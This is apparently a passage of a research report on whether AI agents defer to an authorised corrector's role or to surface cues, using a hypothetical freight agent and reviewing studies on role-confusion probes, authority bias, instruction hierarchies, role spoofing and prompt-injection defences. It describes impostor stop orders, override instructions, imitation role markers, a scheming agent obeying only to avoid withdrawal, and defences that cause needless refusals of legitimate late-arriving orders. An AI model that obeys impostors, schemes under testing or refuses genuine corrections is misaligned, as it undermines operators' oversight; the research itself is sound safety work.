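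Developers also test models before release and choose among them, which can select against motives that training favours. One such test is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, a credible offer of high reward for bad behaviour. The freight company could tell its agent, truthfully, that for one week it will score highest by ignoring Pike's stop orders. An agent that wants reward would ignore them, and one that defers to Pike's role would stop. A schemer would also stop, to avoid being withdrawn, and so would an agent that defers to whatever looks authorised to a grader. To expose that last agent, the company needs a test episode with an impostor good enough to fool its own graders, so that only the person who wrote the episode knows the impostor has no authority.

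## Whether models represent who is speaking separately from how the text sounds

The freight agent's deference can attach to the corrector's role only if the agent has an internal estimate of whether the operator is speaking that depends on more than phrasing and tone. If that estimate rises and falls with the phrasing, a deference value attached to it will behave much like one attached to the phrasing itself.

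Four studies from 2026 bear on whether language models represent who is speaking separately from how the text sounds. They examine which part of a conversation a model assigns a text to, whose claims it believes, and whose instructions it follows. None of them includes a correction event, such as someone ordering an agent to stop or trying to modify it.

### Probes that can learn only the tag

A probe trained on ordinary conversations to identify role tags could identify almost all of them correctly from style alone, because text inside user tags nearly always sounds like a user.

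In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) removed this confound. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five kinds of role tag: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They then trained a linear probe on the model's activations for the passage's words, excluding the tags. Because the same words appeared under all five tags, the probe could distinguish the tags only by their effect on the activations. They also added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its tag.

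For each word or word fragment, the probe gives a probability for each of five roles, and the five add up to 1. Ye and colleagues applied it to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each reply. They ran the conversation with its correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside user tags. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to each text's original role.

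| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's reply | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's message | 74% | 75% | 82% |

When all the text was in user tags, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2 percent chance of being user text. The probe was not trained on conversations, so its success without tags means that text written like reasoning shifts the activations in much the same way as a reasoning tag does.

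The team repeated the test on four open models with 200 real conversations, this time putting everything inside tool tags. If the tags determined how the models represented the text, users' messages would read as almost entirely tool output.

| Model | Reads as user / tool, in user tags | Reads as user / tool, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% / 3.8% | 85.2% / 10.1% |
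| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% / 5.3% | 78.7% / 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% / 4.1% | 75.7% / 19.5% |

The models' own replies kept their original reading even more firmly, at 85 to 98 percent inside tool tags.

The tags still had some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the user reading was about 20 times the tool reading under user tags and about 4 times under tool tags. In the two other models where the ratio can be calculated, it fell from 17 to 4 and from 23 to 8. Changing the tag therefore reduced the ratio by a factor of roughly three to five, but the style had made it so high that the user reading was still much larger than the tool reading.

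For system text, position mattered more than the tag. Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The probe gave that prompt only about a 5 percent chance of being system text, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100 percent. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b and warn that training on system prompts varies greatly between models. If the freight agent worked the same way, it might barely represent a correctly tagged order from Helen Pike as a system message when the order arrived late in a long job.

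These readings correlate with model behavior. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 of Geng and colleagues' contradictory system and user instructions. The ratio of the system reading to the user reading predicted, with a score of 0.74, whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's. Guessing scores 0.5, and prompt length scored 0.59. Models' misreading of roles also predicts when they comply with harmful requests.

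### What a shared direction leaves open

A role, as Ye and colleagues use the term, corresponds to a channel in the freight example. Pike and her successor write through the same channel, so these probes could not tell them apart even if they identified every tag correctly. The results concern whether a model keeps the channel separate from surface cues, which is easier than working out who holds an office.

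Ye and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent text tagged as reasoning separately from text that sounds like reasoning, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The five copies of each training passage had the same style, so training did not penalize the probe for using features that style also affects.

The experiment shows that tags and style share a direction, but a representation of the tag that is less mixed with style could exist elsewhere in the activations. For example, suppose t is +1 for a user tag and −1 for a tool tag, and s is +1 for text that sounds like a user and −1 for text that sounds like tool output. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, t + 3s and t. When s is constant, both numbers separate the tags equally well, so a standard probe would weight them equally and read 2t + 3s. For user-like text in a tool tag, that reading is 1, so the probe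 would classify the text as "user". A probe trained on examples where tag and style conflict would learn to rely on the second number and classify the text as "tool" every time. The experiment tested only linear probes, on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

A partial check in *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) suggests that the shared direction matters more in some models than in others. The paper presents a defence that adjusts a model's activations to make it less likely to obey instructions in retrieved documents. In gpt-oss-20b, a role reading like that of Ye and colleagues predicted whether the model would follow such instructions, and adjusting the activations along the role direction changed how often it did. In Qwen3-30B, the reading predicted nothing useful, and an adjustment of comparable strength had no effect. Russinovich calls the role reading a "model-specific correlate".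 Something else seems to determine which instructions Qwen3-30B follows, and a deference value in that model might attach to that instead.

### Sources and users

The tags mark which channel a text came through. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used trivia to study a separate question, whether models distinguish the party behind a statement. They gave models questions with two possible answers and added an endorsement of the wrong one, either from "the verified source" or from a user who wrote, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the wrong answer.

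In seven of eight models, the verified source overturned 45 to 88 percent of the answers the model had got right without it. In the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, it overturned 0.6 percent. The user usually had less influence than the source. The source raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. But in Qwen3.5, the user had about 85 percent as much effect as the source.

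Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording while keeping the question and the wrong answer the same. The weakest version was "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y." A firmer one was "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y", and the strongest was "According to the verified source, it is X." In all five open-weight models they tested, the weakest version changed the fewest answers and the strongest changed the most.

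Calling the source verified affected Gemma-4's answers much more than stating the claim firmly. The model gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time after the hedged wording and 21 percent after the firm wording, but 66 and 67 percent of the time after two versions that named a verified source. Nothing in the prompt verified the source, so the model was responding to the word "verified", which anyone can type, including an impostor.

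To see whether the models handled sources and users differently inside, Kumar and Chopra computed a direction for each from the difference between average activations with that endorsement and without it. They then removed each direction in turn, replacing the activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. The table shows how many percentage points each removal added to or took from the models' agreement with the wrong answer.

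| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with wrong source | Agreement with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

As a control, Kumar and Chopra removed a direction for the model's general assistant persona, which changed agreement with the source by less than three points in these three models. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, the control cut agreement by 70 points, as much as removing the source direction did, so they drew no conclusion from that model.

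In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source or user direction mainly reduced agreement with that same endorser. If these models did not distinguish source from user, removing either direction would affect agreement with both about equally. The separation in OLMo-3.1 is one-sided. Removing the user direction left agreement with the source unchanged, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

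These differences are surprisingly large given that the two directions are almost parallel. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, is 0.91 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. Removing one of two directions with cosine c leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length, which is 41 percent in Qwen3.5 and only 10 percent in GPT-OSS. Yet GPT-OSS agreed with the user slightly more often after the source direction was removed. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents the kind of endorser. They present this as an interpretation, since they did not isolate the shared part.

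If the same is true of deference, a role signal could be small compared with the general signal that someone is giving an order and still have a large effect on behaviour. A researcher could easily miss it, because the agent might treat Pike and an impostor differently even if its activations for them were 99 percent alike.

### Changing the speaker without changing the text

The two endorsements differed in certainty and position as well as speaker. The source's endorsement was unhedged and came in a note before the question, while the user was only "pretty sure" and spoke after it. The two directions could therefore partly track these differences, just as a direction fitted to Pike's orders and an impostor's clumsy imitations could partly track tone.

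Kumar and Chopra addressed some of this with a second intervention. They used prompts that first identified the speaker, as either "a verified expert source" or "the user", and then quoted exactly the same claim. For these tests they built a new direction from activations averaged over the words of the endorsement. If s is the average shift that a source causes and u the shift that a user causes, the shared part is m = (s + u)/2, and the new direction is

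d = (s − u) − [((s − u) · m)/(m · m)]m.

This is the difference between the source and the user, minus any component along the shared part. Adding it to the activations or subtracting it makes the representation of one kind of speaker more like that of the other in the rest of the network, without changing the text.

Pushing source prompts towards the user closed 55 to 61 percent of the gap in agreement between source and user prompts. In GPT-OSS, it closed 30.5 points of a 50-point gap. Pushing user prompts towards the source raised agreement by 32 points. The effects went in the expected direction in all three models, under three wordings, and with the endorsement before or after the question. These results are stronger evidence than the removals because Kumar and Chopra fixed the settings before testing on 512 new questions, whereas for the removals they reported layers and strengths that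 had worked well in a search.

They caution that the contrast "does not establish that the patch changes only speaker identity". The prompts describe the source as a verified expert and the user simply as the user, so the direction might represent expertise or verification. It might work equally well between two users if one of them were a verified expert. The freight company would face the same ambiguity if it compared orders from "the authorised operator" with orders from "a customer". To isolate the operator's role, it would have to compare two people described identically except for whether they currently hold the post.

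### Emotional tone and certainty

A note from a verified source also sounds positive and assured, so Kumar and Chopra checked whether emotional tone explained their results. They used a lexicon of English words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how exciting it is). They fitted a direction for each from contrasts between high-rated and low-rated words.

They compared the valence and arousal directions with an authority direction, which they had fitted by contrasting prompts with and without a source's endorsement. Its cosine with either emotional direction was at most about 0.1. Removing both emotional directions from Qwen3.5 barely changed its rate of wrong answers, from 39.8 to 40.6 percent. Removing the part of the authority direction unrelated to valence or arousal cut the rate to 5 percent. Across four models, removing this part reduced agreement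 with the wrong source by 35 to 72 points.

This makes it unlikely that the models were responding to pleasant or exciting language, but it doesn't rule out a response to the flat, certain tone that matters most in Pike's orders, because a calm, neutral sentence can express complete certainty. The control also didn't use the lexicon's ratings for dominance, which is closer to the sound of command. A control for the freight agent would need a direction for certainty, fitted on sentences unrelated to orders or authority.

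Kumar and Chopra found that projections onto Gemma-4's authority direction rose with the strength of the endorsement, but removing the direction lowered agreement with the wrong source only from 58.7 to 55.8 percent. A direction in the freight agent might similarly track the corrector's role but have little effect on whether the agent defers.

### Credentials and stated rank

Both endorsers in the trivia experiments offered information. An operator has a different kind of authority, because the agent should stop when she says so, whether or not she knows more about the schedule. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, comes closer to this distinction.

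Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment in which airmen judged ambiguous images with a partner they believed was of higher or lower rank. In the new version, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated a film review between 0 and 1. Each copy then received information about the other, along with both ratings, and could revise its own. Barkett counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

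In a pilot, the prompts gave the copies different credentials and expertise. The less qualified copy deferred only 6 percentage points more often than its partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). In the main experiment, Barkett called one copy "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. The junior copy then deferred in 59.2 percent of trials and the senior copy in 24.1 percent, a gap of 35 points. When the prompts described the two as equals, they deferred in 44.1 and 42.5 percent of trials.

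Barkett concludes that the model was following an instruction about how to weigh its partner's view, and that social signals of status had little effect on it. This fits GPT-5.4's response to the user who claimed to be an expert. The result is moderately encouraging for attaching deference to role, since a stated rank is closer to an office than a list of qualifications is. But the prompt stated each copy's rank, so neither had to work out who was in charge, whereas the freight agent must infer this from a signature and a register. The revised prompts also introduced titles, a hierarchy and a rule of precedence together, so we can't tell from the thesis which of them mattered.

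Another of Barkett's findings would be more worrying for correction if it held up. When GPT-4.1-nano worked with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, naming the weaker model as the senior partner had almost no effect, and both models deferred about 75 percent of the time. Barkett takes this to mean that differences in capability override stated rank. By analogy, a very capable agent might give little weight to a corrector's role if the corrector seemed less capable than itself.

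At least part of the result could simply reflect how often the models disagree. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, and Barkett's measure cannot record deference when they agree. Different models probably disagree more often, which would raise both models' deference rates even if neither judged the other's ability. GPT-3.5-turbo also deferred between 74 and 78 percent of the time whatever title it had, so it may have ignored titles.

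### Authority granted and authority claimed

In Barkett's main experiment, the rank came from the prompt that set up the task, whereas an impostor's authority comes only from his own message. Russinovich found that models can represent these two kinds of authority differently.

While building his defence, he compared documents that claimed authority for their own instructions with documents whose authority came from the legitimate context, for instance because the user had asked the model to follow their instructions. The internal signal that his defence suppresses was weak or absent when the context had granted the authority. He calls granted authority "a different object". In a control, the context either denied the document any authority or merely mentioned its instructions. The signal depended on whether the context had granted authority, so mentioning the instructions was not enough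 to produce the difference.

Of these results, this one comes closest to distinguishing role from surface cues. The same sentence in a document can have authority or lack it, depending on what someone else has said. The freight company's register similarly grants authority to whoever it lists. An agent that tracked such grants could in principle obey Pike's successor and ignore Pike.

However, the grant was itself text, and the model had to recognise that it came from someone entitled to make it. If the model recognises users by their style, as Ye and colleagues' probes suggest, text that merely sounds like a user might be able to grant authority too. Russinovich did not test a grant that expires, so his result provides little evidence about whether the agent would stop obeying Pike after she left the post.

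### Distinct categories and unreliable sorting

Models seem to distinguish sources from users, and granted authority from claimed authority, yet they often identify the speaker by how the text sounds. Both can be true because a model can have separate categories for speakers and still put a text in the wrong one. Kumar and Chopra's models treated a verified source differently from a user, but they took a few words of plain text as proof that a source was speaking.

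A calculation with invented numbers shows what this would do to the freight agent. Let c be the agent's internal estimate, between 0 and 1, that the current operator is speaking. Suppose training has attached deference entirely to this estimate, so that the agent complies with probability

p = σ(8(c − 0.5)).

The phrasing has no direct effect on compliance, but it does affect c.

| Message | Estimate c | Complies |
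|---|---|---|
| Pike's usual order | 0.95 | 97% |
| Case A: Pike, hesitant words | 0.30 | 17% |
| Case B: impostor, usual words | 0.80 | 92% |

The agent ignores Pike when she hesitates and obeys the impostor, so a tester who saw only its behaviour could not tell whether its deference was attached to the corrector's role or to surface cues. A tester who could adjust c directly, as Kumar and Chopra adjusted their models' representation of who was speaking, could tell, because compliance would change with c even though the words stayed the same.

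The distinction affects what a developer should repair. If deference is attached to phrasing, contrast episodes have to move it to another feature. In this example, deference is already attached to the right concept, but the agent needs to recognise more reliably when that concept applies. Fine-tuning on message roles might help, as might leaving the signature check to ordinary software. Contrast episodes could still help, because they would also update the weights that produce the agent's estimate of who is speaking.

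The evidence for separate categories is also weaker for the operator's role than for broad types of speaker, such as experts and users, which appear throughout the pretraining text. Russinovich's result is the closest, because a grant of authority is specific to one conversation. However, he reports only that a particular signal weakens and does not identify what represents the grant.

The freight company could adapt the method of Ye and colleagues to test whether its agent represents the operator's role. It would write many signed stop orders and place a staff register before each one. Every order would appear twice in identical words, once with a register listing the signatory as the current operator and once with a register listing somebody else. Half the signatories would be former operators, so that a probe could not rely on whether the signatory had ever held the post. A probe trained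 only on activations from the words of the order, and tested on names it had not seen, could succeed only if the agent had compared the signature with the register and carried the result into those activations.

The researchers would then test the probe on hesitant orders from current operators and confident orders from impostors. If its output matched the register of operators in both cases, the agent would have an estimate of role that reward could strengthen. If its output followed the phrasing instead, they should train another probe on orders in both styles before concluding that the agent doesn't represent role, since the first probe could have found a direction that role and style share. If the new probe succeeded, it would mean that the agent represents role, although reward might still reinforce its reliance on phrasing more readily.

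## Whether training on message roles teaches models to track roles

Developers train language models to respond differently to the same words depending on which message contains them. Under an *instruction hierarchy*, such as OpenAI's chain of command, the model should follow the instruction in the higher-ranking message when two conflict. This is the kind of training most similar to rewarding an agent for deferring to an authorised corrector, and researchers have tested what models learn from it.

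A message role marks the channel a message came through, so a model that learned message roles perfectly could still obey Helen Pike when she writes from her old login. But if models learn something else when they are rewarded for tracking a clearly marked message role, there is less reason to expect them to learn who holds an office.

### Obedience to rank in older models

On average, each of the six older models Geng and colleagues tested followed a contradicted system message less than half the time. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on the hierarchy, had the highest averages, at 46 and 41 percent.

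In a further test, the team labelled the two instructions and added a sentence stating which had priority. Obedience rose a great deal, and in all six models it rose more when that sentence was in the user message than in the system message. The models responded to the sentence's content and gave little weight to its source.

Geng and colleagues also report that models obey social rank, such as authority or expertise, more reliably than the system message. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists figures for three of the models. In the social versions, the user message contains both instructions and attributes them to people of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern. Each percentage is the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

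| Model | System over user | Senior over junior | Expert over non-expert | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 42.5% | 54.8% | 52.4% |

These figures are weaker evidence for social rank than they look. If each instruction has the higher rank half the time, as in the system and user tests, a model that ignored rank could score up to 50 percent, and most of the social-rank figures are below that. Models followed the system message far less often, probably because they favoured the user message, and putting both instructions in one message removed that bias. With longer prompts, the two Llama models followed the higher social rank 51 to 61 percent of the time, so rank probably had some influence on them. But anyone can type "the CEO requires", so an unverified title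 is a surface cue.

### The same override in either message

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether hierarchy training teaches models to distinguish message roles. They pointed out that the training data and the usual tests put hostile instructions only in user messages, so a model could do well on both by recognising hostile instructions wherever they appear.

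To find out, they wrote 50 prompts for chatbots in areas such as finance, law and healthcare. Each system message told the chatbot to refuse certain requests, and the user then made one. They also inserted an instruction, either in the user message or at the end of the system message, to ignore the constraints and give the user what they wanted. They sampled ten responses to each prompt.

| Model | Refuses when the override is in the user message | Refuses when it is in the system message |
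|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The writer of the system message has the authority to lift the restriction, but a user does not. A model that tracked message roles would refuse when the override is in the user message (first column) and comply when it is in the system message (second column). Only the location of the override differs between the columns, so the gap measures how much the message role affects the model. The gap was 26 percentage points before training and 0.6 afterwards (about three responses in 500). A tester who checked only overrides in user messages would have seen a nearly perfect score and missed the drop.

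A system message that forbids something and then permits it is contradictory, so refusing is not clearly a mistake. The fine-tuned model may have learned to resolve such contradictions cautiously. Either way, training made it less sensitive to the message role. Similarly, if the freight company trains its agent to refuse customers who write "ignore the stop order and carry on", the agent may also refuse Pike when she lifts her own order.

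### Task type and the start of the text

Wang and colleagues then built a simpler training set to see what models use in place of the message role. Each system message set a task, and each user message contained text that could be read as either material for the task or a new request. For example, the task might be to classify questions as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user might write, "What if humans could live forever?" The right response was "Hypothetical", with no discussion of immortality. The set had about 2,300 examples and no attacks, so models could not learn to succeed by memorising hostile phrases.

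They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and tested it on attacks from online games in which players try to get past a password check. The table gives the share of attacks the model resisted, and the last row shows the results after a change to the training data.

| Training | TensorTrust Hijacking | TensorTrust Extraction | Gandalf Ignore | Gandalf Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
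| None | 4% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Original examples | 33% | 33% | 86% | 90% |
| With swapped examples added | 72% | 96% | 94% | 94% |

In one failure, the model followed a user's request to check a sentence's grammar, although the system message had set a different task. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training set's system messages, so the team suspected that the model followed certain kinds of task wherever they appeared. To test this, they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, and the model's responses hardly changed.

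To remove this shortcut, the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, in which the correct answer ignored the user's text. The model now had to follow a given task in some examples and ignore it in others, so it could no longer use the type of task to decide what to obey. The gains were largest on the two TensorTrust sets.

A second shortcut remained. In training, the system message contained only the task, so the model could identify the task by its position near the start of the text. When the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task, the model became much easier to mislead. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after it. On one type of attack, the first insertion cut the model's success rate from 100 percent to below 50 percent.

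The added sentences also changed the meaning of the prompt, so the team ran two tests of distance alone. They inserted blank tokens before the task and changed the position numbers a transformer uses to locate each token in the text. As the apparent distance from the start grew, the model gradually stopped treating the system message as an instruction. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model gave authority to the earliest text and treated all later text about equally.

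This shortcut would be especially harmful in correction, because an order to stop usually arrives in the middle of a task. Ye and colleagues likewise found that position affected one model's representation of system text more than the tag did.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it refuse requests because they come late in the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested models fine-tuned to resist instructions that outsiders insert into their input. They put two harmless questions from a general-knowledge test in each prompt. After one defence was applied, Llama 3 refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second. The undefended model refused 4 percent of the second questions. Attacks in the defence's training data tend to come late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to refuse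 whatever came late. An agent with this training might ignore a genuine stop order that comes late in its input.

### Stronger markers

Wang and colleagues suspect that shortcuts form because the markers between messages are a weak signal, while pretraining makes models very good at recognising the start of a text. In the terms used in shortcut research, the message role predicts the right response perfectly but has low availability.

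To make it more available, they left a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. They changed this to k + 1 + d and kept the order within each message the same. With d = 512, a user message that would have started at position 9 starts at position 521. An impostor cannot produce this gap by typing, because the software assigns the numbers.

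With the original training examples, the gap raised Llama's resistance to TensorTrust Extraction from 33 to 62 percent and to TensorTrust Hijacking from 33 to 37 percent. In Gemma-2-9b, another open model, resistance rose from 70 to 92 percent for extraction and from 37 to 50 percent for hijacking. Accuracy on ordinary password checks barely changed. When the team also trained on the swapped examples, the gap made both models more robust to sentences inserted before the task, and it did so better than training on examples that contained such insertions.

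Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the gap is a deeper fix than new data. Swapped examples alone raised Llama's resistance to the two TensorTrust sets to 96 and 72 percent, far more than the gap alone did. The gap helped most against the position shortcut, which swapping had left in place.

Zeng and colleagues enforce the hierarchy without any training. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens,

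o = Σₜ αₜvₜ,

where vₜ is the vector from token t and αₜ is the weight the head gives it. They find the heads in which the lower-ranking instruction contributes more to the model's first output token than the higher-ranking one does. In those heads, they multiply the vectors of the higher-ranking instruction by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranking one by 0.25. Obedience to the system message rose from below 18 percent to between 70 and 92 percent.

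The models had therefore processed the system instruction but given it too little influence. However, someone has to specify which instruction the method should strengthen. When Zeng and colleagues strengthened the lower-ranking side in the social conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the senior person fell from 42.1 to 14.9 percent. The freight company could use such a method if ordinary software first checked the signature against the staff register, but the agent would still not have learned who the operator is.

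### Patching one shortcut at a time

Wang and colleagues write that finding and fixing shortcuts leads to "an endless cycle of discovering and patching". Their evidence is two shortcuts in one experimental set-up. This shows that fixing the first was not enough, but it does not establish that the process never ends.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how one fix can lead to the next problem. The markers between messages are special tokens that ordinary text cannot contain. To identify a message's role, a model only has to find the most recent special token and read the label after it, which a two-layer transformer can do. But in ordinary training data, a model can do almost as well by inferring the role from the content or looking for any text that resembles a marker.

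The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations to see how it would learn to identify roles. After ordinary instruction training, it handled normal conversations almost perfectly and resisted imitation role markers, but misleading content fooled it. The researchers then trained it on messages whose content misrepresented their role. It learned to resist those messages but became vulnerable to imitation markers, because its attention had moved from the content to the nearest apparent role marker, genuine or not.

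Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model that both kinds of deception initially fooled, showed a similar limit. Fine-tuning it against imitation markers did not protect it against misleading content. Fine-tuning it against misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of imitation marker to 36.2 percent, but did not help with imitations of Qwen's own format.

Training against misleading content makes content less predictive of the right response. Genuine role markers and imitations of them remain equally predictive until some training example requires a different response to each. Training the freight agent to disregard tone could likewise lead it to trust any line that looks like an entry in the staff register, including one that an impostor typed into his own message.

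Whether patching is endless therefore depends partly on how many cues each round of training separates. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, built a training set in which the kind of task doesn't reveal which instruction to follow. They used 99 text-processing instructions, such as reversing the characters in a message or putting it in capitals. Each example has one instruction in the system message and another in the user message, and each instruction asks the model to process the other message. The correct response applies the system instruction to the user message. Every pair also appears with the instructions swapped, and the set contains 9,544 examples after filtering.

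For each example x, a program computed the right response y⁺ and the response y⁻ that obeys the user instead. The team then used direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]),

where r is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become since training began, and β is a constant. This loss makes obeying the system message more likely relative to obeying the user message.

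Chen and colleagues tested models on four benchmarks that resembled real uses more closely than the training examples did. They measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without conflict. Training raised this score by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. The gains extended to conflicts involving tool outputs and to several languages, although every training example was an English system message followed by a user message. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

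This is evidence against an endless cycle, since one well-designed set of examples helped with many conflicts it did not include. But two other cues still matched the message role in every training example. The system message always came first, and its instruction always referred to "the user message", while the user's instruction referred to "the system message". The wording is unlikely to explain gains on realistic tasks, but order could explain some of them, because system messages usually precede user messages and requests usually precede tool outputs. A model that had learned to obey the earlier instruction could do well on many hierarchy tests and still ignore Pike's instruction halfway through a job.

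### Correction episodes that separate the cues

Cases A to D can test what an agent's deference attaches to, but they would make a poor training set alone. Hesitant words appear only in case A, where the agent should accept the correction. The standard order appears in B, C and D, and the agent should decline in two of the three. An agent trained on these cases could learn that hesitation signals authority, and then obey any impostor who apologises.

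The freight company can prevent this by pairing every sender with both styles.

| Sender | Standard words, flat tone | Unusual words, hesitant tone |
|---|---|---|
| Pike, in office | Accept | Accept (case A) |
| Successor, in office | Accept (case C) | Accept |
| Pike, after the handover | Decline (case D) | Decline |
| Impostor | Decline (case B) | Decline |

If these eight episodes are equally common, the agent should accept half of Pike's messages, half of everyone else's, and half of the messages in each style, so only role predicts the right response.

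Phrasing and tone still vary together here. To separate them, the company needs messages that use standard words in a hesitant tone ("Sorry, could you maybe stop the current task?") and unusual words in a confident tone ("Drop the schedule now."). That makes 16 combinations, or 32 with a second channel.

Before varying the channel, the company must decide whether a signed order from the operator counts when it arrives in a customer's message. If it does, the agent should accept 16 of the 32 combinations, and role alone determines which. If the order must also come through the system prompt, the agent should accept only eight. The company would then have to repeat those eight more often in training, or the agent might learn that refusing is usually right.

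*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) supports making this decision explicitly. It defines an instruction's privilege by how much the system's designer trusts its source, whereas most training derives privilege from a fixed set of message roles. A staff register records this trust, and the company can change the register without retraining the model to recognise a new tag.

A linear model could learn to rely on role from far fewer than 32 combinations. A neural network might instead memorise a response to each combination, as Cruz and colleagues suspected of their film-review models. The company should therefore train on most of the combinations and keep a few for testing. If the agent obeys a hesitant successor despite never having seen one in training, it has probably done more than memorise responses.

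The experiments on message roles identify several other things to vary:

- **Position.** Genuine and false orders should both appear early and late in a job, with different amounts of text before them.
- **Content.** Every order, including orders to resume work, should appear with both authorised and unauthorised senders.
- **Apparent proof.** Some impostors should include their own imitation of a register entry, so that the agent learns to consult the real register.
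- **Rank.** If several offices can correct the agent, training should include conflicts between every pair of them.

The number of pairs grows quickly as levels are added. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a hierarchy with five levels, from the platform's rules down to tool outputs, and therefore ten pairs of levels. An agent trained only on conflicts between operators and customers might not respond consistently when Pike and her manager disagree.

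### What reinforcement might change

Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, as did most of the defences that produced these shortcuts. Correction training would probably use at least some reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes which responses the agent learns from, but it cannot separate cues that coincide in every episode.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant reinforcement experiment. They gave GPT-5-Mini simple instructions in a high-ranking message, and a second model wrote a conflicting lower-ranking message. The second model tested its message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it before the training step. A program then scored GPT-5-Mini's responses. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Paid human attackers, who could keep refining their attempts, succeeded on 36.2 percent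 of tasks before training and 11.7 percent afterwards.

This procedure partly automates patching, because the attacking model looks for new weaknesses as training removes the old ones. But the attacker could write only lower-ranking messages, so it could not find cases where the target model wrongly ignored a legitimate higher-ranking one. Guo and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by adding harmless requests that looked forbidden. In one, the higher-ranking message gave a password and said it was not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counted as a failure.

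Leaving these examples out raised robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent. But it lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and helpfulness on safety-related requests from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. A developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have chosen the worse training set. The freight company would make a similar mistake if it trained on impostors without enough unusual but genuine orders.

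The improvement also depended on which ranks conflicted. Robustness rose from 84 to 95 percent when system and user instructions conflicted, and from 83 to 95 percent when developer and user instructions did. It stayed at 86 percent when system and developer instructions conflicted. The model may have learned to distrust user messages without learning much about how system and developer messages rank against each other.

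Results from other comparisons of reinforcement or preference training are mixed. Zeng and colleagues report that adding preference training after supervised training raised Qwen2.5-7B's rule-following score from 24.9 to 53.3 percent but cut its safety score from 61.2 to 20.7 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, both scores rose. *HIPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that treats obedience to the system prompt as a constraint, and reports that this redirects the model's attention towards the system prompt. But the share of attention on the system prompt at the start of a response rose only from 82.2 to 82.7 percent, which is weak evidence that the model had learned a new way of identifying authority.

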